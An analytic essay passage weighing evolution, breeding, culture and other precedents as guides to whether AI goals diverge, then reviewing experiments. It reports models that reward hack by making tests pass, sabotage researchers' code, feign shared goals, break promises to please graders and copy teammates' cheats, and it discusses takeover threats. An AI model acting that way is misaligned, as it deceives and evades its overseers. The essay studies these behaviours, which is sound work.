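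Philosophers disagree about what a survivor should conclude. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers in their reference class. If that class is everyone who belongs to a surviving species, every member has a safe history under both hypotheses, so a safe history is not evidence for either. Under the self-indication assumption, observers should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. If divergence is rare, 90 species survive instead of 10, so if their populations are similar, even odds shift to a 90% probability that divergence is rare. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this assumption has strange results. For example, anyone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

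The lack of ruins from earlier intelligent species may mean only that intelligence is rare. One of Cannell's commenters suggests another possibility, that intelligent species usually stop being biological, so the change happens only once and we are going through it. Shulman and Bostrom explain why no second intelligent species is alive today. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and caused many extinctions. If the first intelligent species usually does this, civilisations will mostly find themselves alone even if intelligence evolves easily.

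A history of success can also hide how difficult the success was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from Robin Hanson in which people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Three of the locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In a typical success, those three might take 15, 17 and 19 minutes, and we could not tell from the times which was which. Similarly, if humanity survived a period in which its new desires could easily have ended it, we might be unable to tell from its survival how great the danger had been.

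However, the bias does not affect everything in the record. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second view 100 times as likely as the first, because we could have existed without it. A taste for sweetness that has outlived its usefulness is probably similar, since people could have existed with or without it. Such mild divergence can therefore count as ordinary evidence, while the absence of a past catastrophe should perhaps count for less. The bias also doesn't rule out a future catastrophe.

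Researchers who study life on other planets have the same difficulty. Life appeared on Earth at least 3.8 billion years ago, but this early start may not show that life starts easily. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) argues that evolution needed nearly 4 billion years to produce intelligent observers. If it always takes about that long, observers will find that life started early on their own planet, however rarely life starts at all.

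*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) argues that a single data point is "certainly not devoid of information". Using the timing of events on Earth and allowing for the selection effect, it finds odds of 3 to 2, or a 60% probability, that intelligence is rare. A single case can therefore shift belief, especially if we know when its events happened, but perhaps not by much.

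### Exploding cars

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Quintin Pope wrote that human evolution offers "very little usable evidence" about AGI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he went further, saying there was no reason to cite human evolution at all when forecasting how AI will develop.

In Pope's example, engineers have built several working car prototypes, and someone warns that more powerful versions will burst into flames because cars made by an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. The engineers discover that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Pope thinks other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this. They might even learn the wrong lesson and put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank catching fire.

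If we understand what caused an outcome, and AI development lacks that cause, the outcome should not affect forecasts about AI. Pope applies this general rule to both the sudden rise in human abilities and the gap between human values and genetic fitness.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this rule would throw out most or almost all arguments from past cases. Under it, for example, a banking crisis would become irrelevant once economists traced it to a type of loan that banks no longer make. Mowshowitz also thinks the exploding cars would be informative. If a company that built the world's most functional cars turned out to use landmines as hubcaps, we would learn something about how far to trust companies to notice obvious dangers.

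Pope answered in a comment on the *Response* that most pairs of facts, such as the pattern of dust on his pillow and the state of North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, have no bearing on each other. He also reads Soares as thinking that the sudden human leap was almost certain if some general cause operates in all such processes, and almost impossible otherwise, which would make the leap very strong evidence for a general cause. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. This takes the change from 0.3 to 0.8 in the earlier example to its limit.

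Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously pursued their genetic fitness, it would be crazy not to change our expectations of AI. He concludes that what did happen must be evidence too. He is right that if one outcome would have lowered a belief, the opposite outcome must raise it, but it need not raise it by much. Suppose the actual outcome had a probability of 0.999 if divergence is hard to avoid and 0.99 if ordinary care prevents it. A 50% belief that divergence is hard to avoid would have fallen to 9% after the opposite outcome, but it rises only to 50.2% after the actual one. Human history would then be evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but it would hardly matter, as Pope says. Pope calls the imagined history more or less impossible and says that it would contradict nearly all his models of how such processes gain abilities.

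The disagreement then comes down to how sure Pope can be about the causes, and Kulveit, for one, doubts that anybody understands the human leap well enough. The same kind of doubt applies to explanations of human goals. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Pope has explained the human outcome correctly, in which case both hypotheses give it a probability of 0.9. If he is wrong, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, as before. The overall probability under the second hypothesis is

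0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

and even odds become 56%. A good but uncertain explanation reduces the weight of a case without removing it.

Pope wants forecasters to work out what causes the outcomes in humans and in AI, use human history to revise their view of any shared causes, and then see what follows for AI. He does not want them to estimate how similar the two cases are and adjust the risk accordingly. Suppose that agents simply do what their training reinforces. This would be fairly good news for AI, but it also predicts that modern people will behave very differently from their ancestors, because each generation learns from different experiences. The human outcome is therefore compatible with a harmless one in AI, even if both share this cause.

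He thinks human brains are more instructive. They learn without gradient descent, so other learning rules can compete with it, at least in systems built like brains. They also need much less data than GPT-4 did, so designs that learn from less data must exist. Both claims are about what is possible, so a single working example is enough to prove them.

Norton's account of bismuth partly supports Pope, because outward resemblance justifies an inference only if some fact connects the cases. But anyone who calls a case irrelevant must also show that its cause is absent from the new one. This is easy to check for landmines but harder for goals, because natural selection and gradient descent both act on results, and different motives can produce the same results. This shared feature keeps the human case somewhat relevant to AI.

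How much the human case should shift someone's belief also depends on what else they know. *The evolution argument sucks* compares the problem to forecasting a war's casualties. The average of past wars is a reasonable starting point, but almost any direct evidence about the war itself will outweigh it. The essay accepts that broad analogies such as evolution may have been a reasonable part of AI forecasts made in 2005, but argues that even poor evidence from trained systems is now much better. The formula for rates gives a similar result. If someone's estimate already rests on 100 relevant cases, one more can change it by less than a percentage point.

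## How to weigh rival analogies against each other

A forecaster who uses five precedents for AI training has to decide how much weight to give each. One simple but questionable method is to count the ways each precedent resembles AI training and give the most weight to the one with the most resemblances. John Stuart Mill thought something like this would work. He reasoned that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that the second has any further property of the first.

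The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes two problems with Mill's rule. Nobody knows how to count properties, so "learns from results" could be one similarity between evolution and gradient descent or half a dozen. People also don't choose the properties at random, because those who favour an analogy list similarities and its critics list differences.

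### Features that produce the outcome

Some similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion being drawn. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but nobody would conclude from this that lines of the same length tend to gather in groups, even though "has the same colour as" and "has the same length as" follow the same logical rules.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed two conditions that rule out arguments like this. The features that two cases share must be causally connected to the outcome in the first case, and the second case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. The old theory of heat as a fluid fails the second condition. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones, but unlike a fluid, its amount can change as it flows, because heat can turn into work.

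Another philosopher, Paul Bartha, sets much the same requirements in two steps. An advocate of an analogy must first explain how the known similarities lead to the outcome in the original case, then check that no critical difference would prevent that outcome in the new case. The explanation determines which differences matter. In 1993, for example, McKay argued that since microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for the earlier, less similar Mars. A similarity between evolution and AI training could likewise make goal divergence less likely. For example, both expose learners to varied conditions, which makes a wrong goal harder to mistake for the right one.

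Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general list of conditions can identify sound analogies. As with bismuth and wax, each sound analogy depends on a particular fact, which people have to establish by investigation. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain peaks catching the sun before the plains did. His inference depends on the fact that sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows on both the Earth and the moon. Norton points out that the comparison with the Earth is hardly needed, since Galileo could have thought of someone turning their head in a lamplit room, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first. The moon also has depressions that look like seas, but no shared fact supports that comparison, and they contain no water.

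Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that there is no universal formal logic of analogy. But Norton's theory gives little guidance when nobody is sure what the shared fact is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Nobody is sure in the case of AI training, so Bartha's two steps are more useful here.

These tests may be too strict, because analogies sometimes succeed before anyone knows the causes. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new drug, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it shared morphine's narcotic effects, and trials on animals and then people showed that it was a good painkiller. A loose analogy was enough for Schaumann because it only had to suggest an experiment. Darwin used selective breeding in a similar way, writing that it made natural selection probable "in some very slight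 degree" and so worth testing. The comparison between human evolution and AI is easily good enough to suggest experiments, but it needs to pass the stricter tests to support a forecast that divergence is likely.

### Five precedents compared

The first step is to say what causes goal divergence in each precedent. The table compares the precedents with AI training on five features that might cause or prevent divergence, and on when divergence appears.

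| | AI training | Evolution | Lifetime learning | Breeding | Culture | Corporations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is adjusted, and how finely | Every parameter, a little at a time | Genes, through chance variation | Brain connections, a little at a time | Genes, through choice of parents | Ideas and habits, as people copy and alter them | Pay, rules and staff |
| Who sets the criterion | Developers, partly through users' ratings | Nobody | Mostly innate reward circuits | The breeder | Whoever decides what to copy | Owners and managers |
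| Can the learner represent the intended goal? | Increasingly well | No, until very recently | Yes, once old enough | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does correction continue? | Yes, until release, then in later versions | Selection continues, but nobody corrects | Yes, for life | Yes, while people control mating | Yes, by other people | Yes, but often late |
| Does the agent outgrow its overseer? | Possibly, by a long way | There was no overseer | It may outgrow its parents, but not society | No | No single overseer | Sometimes its owners, but not society |
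| When does divergence appear? | In dispute | Late in behaviour, though the mismatch is old | In childhood | When criteria are careless or selection stops | Gradually, across a population | Once rewards depend on a poor measure |

No precedent matches AI training on every feature. Lifetime learning comes closest in how finely the process adjusts the learner. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, agrees with Pope that evolution and gradient descent differ critically in this respect.

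*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* combines two of the precedents, taking the fine adjustment from lifetime learning and the choice of what to reward from breeding. It says that a dog's genome can't hold a concept such as "what people want from a companion", whereas a large language model can write a good list of those wants. The essay concludes that carefully trained models might turn out better than dogs, but accepts that a model can understand what its developers want without wanting it too, much as Wells Fargo's bankers understood their customers' wishes without sharing them.

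The same example can also lead to different forecasts, depending on the precedent it illustrates. Barnett and colleagues say that someone who grows up where everybody regards lending at interest as immoral will very reliably come to share that view, which they take as evidence that you get what you train for. S.K.'s point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers that upbringing has been much less reliable at preventing extramarital sex. The lending example is also less reassuring as a case of cultural evolution. Medieval Christians learned that lending at interest was a sin, but most Christians today have savings accounts or mortgages. The norm disappeared even though each generation may have learned faithfully from the one before.

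All five precedents are weakest as guides to an agent that outgrows its overseer. No child, dog or company has become more capable than everyone who might correct it, and evolution had no overseer to outgrow. Barnett and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, using the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in the same middle range, where people can find and correct faults, as people could if they bred or engineered cleverer humans over many generations. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general point with an analogy to people who try to enslave young dragons. The dragons will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up slowly would make them safer.

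In human history, greater power mostly let people act on desires they already had. If AI is similar, the first four features in the table affect whether a system has a wrong goal, and the fifth affects how much harm the system does. The four precedents other than evolution could then be good guides to how often goals diverge but poor guides to how dangerous the divergence is.

### An illustrative weighting

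A forecaster might try to combine the precedents by giving each a weight. Suppose that the chance of serious divergence is 0.9 if AI training is like evolution in the ways that matter, 0.4 if it is like lifetime learning, 0.3 if it is like breeding, 0.6 if it is like cultural evolution and 0.5 if it is like running a corporation. These numbers are invented. Someone who gives evolution a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1 gets

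(0.6 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.72

Someone else gives evolution 0.1, lifetime learning and breeding 0.4 each, and culture and corporations 0.05 each:

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.05 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.43

The two forecasters agree on what each precedent implies, so their forecasts differ only because they weight the precedents differently. If evolution has a weight of w and the other four share the rest equally, the forecast is 0.45 + 0.45w, so the more a forecaster already favors evolution as a model, the higher the result. In 2022, Pope put most of the weight on human learning, which gives 0.44 if breeding, culture and corporations share the remaining 36%.

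The calculation is still useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Suppose new research on dogs persuades both forecasters that the figure for breeding should be 0.6 instead of 0.3. The first forecaster's estimate rises only from 0.72 to 0.75, and the second's rises from 0.43 to about 0.55. If they want to agree, they would do better to discuss why one of them gives evolution six times as much weight as the other.

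A weighted average also assumes that exactly one of the precedents is right, although AI training could share causes of divergence with several. Suppose that a company's reward is a poor measure of what it wants, which leads to serious divergence with a probability of 0.5, and that it also selects carelessly among its models, which does so independently with a probability of 0.3. The chance that at least one of these goes wrong is

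1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65

which is higher than either figure, whereas an average would lie between them. Safeguards can combine too. If developers have both the fine control of lifetime learning and the breeder's choice of what to reward, the chance of divergence might be below 0.3, the lowest of the five figures.

### Precedents that share a brain

Several analogies that support the same conclusion make an argument stronger, as textbooks often say, but only if the analogies could fail separately. Lifetime learning, cultural evolution and corporations all depend on human brains, so they may fail together. If each pair is correlated at 0.5, the three count as only 1.5 independent analogies by the formula for effective sample size.

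Suppose that Byrnes is right that people have innate social drives which an AI system might lack, and that these drives keep divergence modest in all three precedents. The figures for a system without them might each be 0.3 higher, at 0.7 for lifetime learning, 0.9 for culture and 0.8 for corporations. The second forecaster's answer would then rise from about 0.43 to 0.58. Dogs descend from wolves that lived in packs, so breeders may also have relied on social drives that were already there. If they did, the figure for breeding would rise to 0.6 and the answer to about 0.70. The second forecaster would then almost agree with the first while still giving evolution a weight of only 0.1.

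Human brains come with rewards for cruelty and dominance, as *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out, and developers don't have to build these into an AI. If such rewards cause much of the divergence in people, all three figures are too high rather than too low. A forecaster who relies mostly on human cases should therefore be less confident in either direction than the number of cases suggests.

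Norton's approach suggests putting less effort into weighing the analogies and more into establishing the facts that those judgments depend on. For example, researchers could investigate whether a model that understands a goal is more likely to adopt it, instead of arguing over whether the model is more like a child or a dog. Philosophers of archaeology recommend something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they combine moderately strong analogies with other kinds of evidence and ask whether the trait in question tends to stay stable across cultures.

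### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Before he co-wrote the Mechanize essay, Matthew Barnett argued that people who discuss AI risk should mostly stop relying on analogies. One of his examples comes from a podcast on which the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but it is alien to its owners and could tear off someone's face as an adult, however well they raised it. Barnett asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been just as valid. He suspects that people choose the animal that suits their conclusion. He similarly asks why those who expect divergence compare AI training to human evolution instead of to learning within a lifetime.

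Barnett accepts that the example of a chimpanzee shows a friendly-looking AI could be dangerous. He objects to using it to suggest that this is likely, because a vivid picture can make people feel they have a model of how AI systems work when they don't. He doesn't object to analogies that only explain an idea, but he thinks anyone who uses a case to support a forecast should look for every relevant case, including those that count against the forecast.

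One objection is that golden retrievers are a more cherry-picked example than chimpanzees, because people have domesticated so few species. Barnett answered that hardly anyone breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas gradient descent constantly selects AI systems for it. The rarity of domesticable animals is a reason to doubt that an arbitrary mind would make a good starting point, while Barnett's answer is about how people select for good behaviour afterwards. A forecast needs to consider both the starting point and the selection, and each analogy covers only one of them.

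Another defence of the chimpanzee analogy is that it counters some people's assumption that AI systems, like children, will become good if treated kindly, since a chimpanzee raised in a loving home is still a chimpanzee. Barnett replied that this again shows only a possibility, and that he sees no strong reason to believe that appearances are deceptive with AI.

The hardest objection for Barnett to answer is about his alternative to analogy. He expects AI systems to arrive gradually, fill jobs that people design for them and share most of our concepts, and in 2024 he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. A critic objected that any extrapolation involves choosing which trends to continue and whether to continue them in a straight line. Nobody has direct evidence about systems that do not exist yet, so every forecast of them must start from some reference class, and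 an analogy at least makes that choice visible. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that people typically use analogies in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments.

This is a good reason to allow analogies, but not to give any of them much weight. Commenters on Barnett's argument suggested that someone who offers an analogy could also name a plausible rival and explain why it fits less well. They also suggested that if each side keeps answering the other's reference class with a new one, neither has found a class good enough to supply a base rate. By that second rule, none of the five precedents for AI training can supply a base rate at present, because informed people dispute every one of them.

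### The charge that the theory cannot be tested

In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues make a more serious accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a theory needs evidence before anyone should trust its predictions, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none that anyone can check on earlier ones. They do not ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had always been compatible with both.

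Yudkowsky and Soares cite current models as evidence of alien drives. Their examples include the chatbots that fed delusions, a flattering version of ChatGPT, and Grok's antisemitic outbursts under the name "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that antisemitism, flattery and cheating are familiar human faults, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better. S.K. replies with a stranger example, in which ChatGPT's GPT-4o version developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post about it online. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be much comfort, since people with ordinary human drives supported the Nazis. That is a fair point about danger, but it weakens the support for the analogy with evolution, because if models pick up human faults from human writing, lifetime learning or culture is the better precedent.

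The essay also disputes the argument that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly motives. Its example is a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. This could be generosity or a plot to poison everyone, but we don't suspect a plot without specific evidence. The example is persuasive because we have long experience of colleagues and know how rarely they poison one another, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems powerful enough to take over. The colleague also didn't go through training that rewarded appearing generous. Still, the essay is right that the possibility of a hidden motive is not evidence for one.

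Some defenders deny that the pessimists' theory is untestable. One argued on LessWrong that a theory can be falsified only relative to a rival theory. The pessimists predicted general AI systems that act as agents when many people expected only specialised tools, or no such AI in their lifetimes, and those predictions could have failed. If an optimist expects the same systems and differs only in expecting a good outcome, neither theory can be tested against the other. One reply was that a theory can also be unfalsifiable by itself. The claim that the sky may or may not be green, for example, rules nothing out, whatever anyone else believes.

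The defenders are right about the general forecast that AI agents will become very capable, but the dispute is about the agents' goals, and pessimists could still be wrong about those. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes a position between the two sides. It agrees with Barnett and colleagues that a credible theory needs evidence. Because the field is young, it does not treat the variety of the pessimists' arguments as a strong reason to dismiss the risk, but it does treat their disagreement as a reason to be wary of high probabilities.

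Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. This is evidence about how correction works, but it comes from systems too weak to resist correction, and Yudkowsky and Soares also expected such systems to look manageable. Neither side can settle the question with an observation that both theories predict. The two sides would have to name an experiment on a current model for which they expect different results, and commit to their predictions before anyone runs it.

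## What tests on trained models say about the analogies

Few experiments on trained models have begun with rival predictions of this kind. Researchers usually ran the experiments for other reasons, and people who favour an analogy explained the results afterwards. Such explanations count for less than predictions published in advance, because a flexible analogy can fit many different results. The best exception is the question of whether trained models would come to pursue reward itself. Researchers published opposing answers years before anyone had a good way to test them.

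### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model about other subjects. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, it recommended something harmful or said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

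A control experiment helps to tell the analogies apart. The user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class, and training on code with the same flaws did not make the model's other answers worse. Natural selection and breeding both act on what an animal does, and the model learned to write the same bad code in both versions. The two versions differed in what the code implied about its writer. In human writing, someone who secretly plants a flaw in a customer's program usually means harm, while a teacher who shows one to a class does not. The training may have pushed the model towards a type of character it had already learned from earlier text.

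That explanation fits cultural evolution and within-lifetime learning best. In Turner's account of the girl with the biscuit, too, the same act can teach different lessons depending on what the learner has in mind. Evolution fits only in a general way, because training changed something nobody had set out to change. All of these matches were made after the fact.

The breeding analogy fits a follow-up study better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions badly and others well. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they recorded the models' internal activity as the models read each test question, and these recordings partly predicted which questions would later get bad answers. The models' state before fine-tuning therefore mattered, as the starting stock did with Belyaev's foxes,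 where selection made an existing disposition common. They also varied the pace of learning, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but they found no strong example.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic scenarios improved a model's scores on several other tests of alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the work with open models because OpenAI had not published its training data. Samyani and Jozdien trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, or 51,200 answers in all. The model improved in subjects that the training had left out and held up better when prompts told it to play a hostile character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani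 and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

This is roughly what Christiano would expect from breeding for friendliness, though he did not predict this experiment. If both kinds of lesson spread, then spreading is neither good nor bad in itself. But developers can't assume that a reward for one narrow behaviour will change only that behaviour.

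### Cheating with and without permission

Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, but in a study Anthropic published in November 2025, the bad behaviour came from reward. The researchers took a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its models, choosing tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to reward hack, or get the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by making a test program report success.

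The model also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with people who had malicious aims and pretending to share its developers' goals. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12% of attempts. They then gave it ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. After that, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

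In inoculation prompting, a line in the training prompt says that exploiting the tests is acceptable. A model trained this way still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Similarly, a child who takes biscuits with permission gets the same biscuits as one who steals them, but probably does not come to think of herself as a thief. Within-lifetime learning again explains the result more easily than evolution or breeding.

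The corporate analogy explains the cheating well, because the reward was a poor measure of the work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives similar evidence from four games with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. But the analogy doesn't explain the sabotage. Wells Fargo's bankers opened false accounts because the bank rewarded them for it, but there were no reports that they then sabotaged the bank's computers.

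*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a case in which cheating did not spread like this. One of its readers suggests two explanations. Safety training may already have separated cheating from malice in the models the researchers started with. The models' training data may also have described coding agents that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so that they no longer associate cheating with malice. If the second explanation is right, what people write about AI can change what models learn from the same reward.

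Inoculation prompting may not remove the problem either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model behaves well until something in the context triggers the bad behaviour. Developers' corrections, though detailed, may change a model's behaviour only in the situations the developers thought of.

### Whether models come to pursue reward

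Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a trained agent can reliably earn reward without representing it, and Pope expected learners' values not to include reward itself. Other researchers expected the opposite. Richard Ngo and colleagues in 2022, and Joe Carlsmith in 2023, discussed how a capable model might learn to aim at whatever is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its answers. Working out what the grader rewards is a good strategy under almost any reward.

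Ordinary tests cannot settle this, because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what users want. Game-playing agents showed the problem in 2022. One was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right and ignore the coin.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They worked at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. They wrote thousands of fictional news articles, memos and similar documents in which the grader preferred one thing and some other authority preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. In both cases, a model that serves its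 users should follow the users' preference, and one that serves its grader should follow the grader's. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI system behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

Some of the preferences were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Others were between being honest and finishing a task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which rewarded ability and included no safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

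| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The late model also sided with the grader on the trivial preferences more than the early one did, on average over 14 sets of coding tasks. The model's choices changed comparatively little during training when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either against European law, so the late model had not simply become more suggestible.

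The late model broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks. The larger effect came from the other documents, which made the model honest. But its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, and a developer who tested only the copy that had read those other documents would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time.

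Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one measure of coding style, such training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the specific cheats the models had learned, which suggests that at least gpt-oss-120b had acquired a more general tendency to try to please graders.

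The o3 result may not generalize, because it comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from copies without the safety training that a released model gets. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to revise their own documents many times before the method worked. Even so, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that training by reward automatically produces reward-seeking.

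If the o3 result holds, it counts against Pope's expectation that learners will usually not care about reward, but it counts less against Turner's account of how reward works. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a version of that account in which training strengthens or weakens computations that influence what an AI does. One such computation might make a robot grab rubbish whenever it sees some. The thought "What would the grader want?" can be another. The o3 copies had the concept of a grader, whereas the four-year-old had no thought of dopamine to strengthen. They mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their written reasoning on tests designed to reveal this. Turner's mechanism would strengthen such thoughts whenever they came before a high score.

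The experiment also doesn't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. A model might please the grader to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues count that as reward-seeking too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that several similar motives are about as plausible as a desire for reward and carry different risks. The test was also less demanding than Pope's imaginary button, which gives reward in exchange for a relative's death. The person in Pope's example already loves the relative, whereas a model with no safety training may never have cared about keeping promises.

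Another essay, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. It says that the misbehaviour of current systems is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly looks like fitness-seeking. If that is right, today's models seem to pursue something close to the standard that shaped them, whereas people mostly ignore theirs, which is what made human evolution a famous example. The closest precedent would then be the banker who watches the sales figures. Developers may find such models no better, since a grader's standard only approximates what they want.

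### Why varied training may not help

More varied training, such as mazes with blue doors as well as red ones, is the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson, but it cannot rule out the strategy "do whatever the grader rewards". That strategy works in every maze, and adding mazes might even encourage it.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

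Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a model trains for 1,000 rounds, and each round multiplies the odds of any strategy that succeeds in it by 1.01. At the start, reward-seeking is 1,000 times rarer than an ordinary habit that works in one environment. If all the rounds take place in that environment, both grow at the same rate and the habit keeps its lead. Now divide the rounds equally among ten environments, each with its own habit:

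a habit that works in one environment: 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7

reward-seeking, which works in all ten: 1.01^1,000 ≈ 21,000

The ratio of reward-seeking to each habit has now grown by a factor of about 7,700, and reward-seeking is nearly eight times as common. The calculation makes two assumptions, either of which could be wrong: that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the others, and that reward-seeking works as well as the specialised habit in every environment.

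*Physics of RL* used a toy model to propose that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. It was published before Højmark and colleagues reported their results, so the hypothesis counts as a prediction made in advance, but their study did not test it. They compared early and late checkpoints from one training run, so they could not separate the effect of more varied training from the effect of more training. A proper test would train copies of the same model for equally long, some on few kinds of task and others on many.

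*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the mathematics of natural selection directly to training. It uses the Price equation, the general form of the covariance rule for selection, with reward in place of fitness. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question and five are right. Four of the right answers and two of the wrong ones have a confident tone. If training left only answers like the right ones, the share with a confident tone would rise from 60% to 80%, even though the reward never depended on tone. In the study's toy model, unrewarded traits rose when they were positively correlated with what earned reward and fell when the correlation was negative. The equation tracked these changes very closely.

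A trait could not change if none of the model's actions displayed it. This may be why humans and models differ. No ancestor had the concept of genetic fitness, whereas a model that has read about reward and graders can produce thoughts about reward from the start of training. Here the mathematics of evolution supports Pope's explanation of the human case, but it also suggests that his explanation offers little reassurance about models.

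### Cheating that spreads between agents

Cheating can also become common without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents solved problems in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated, although similar agents rarely cheated alone.

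After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, so the rejection gave little protection. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

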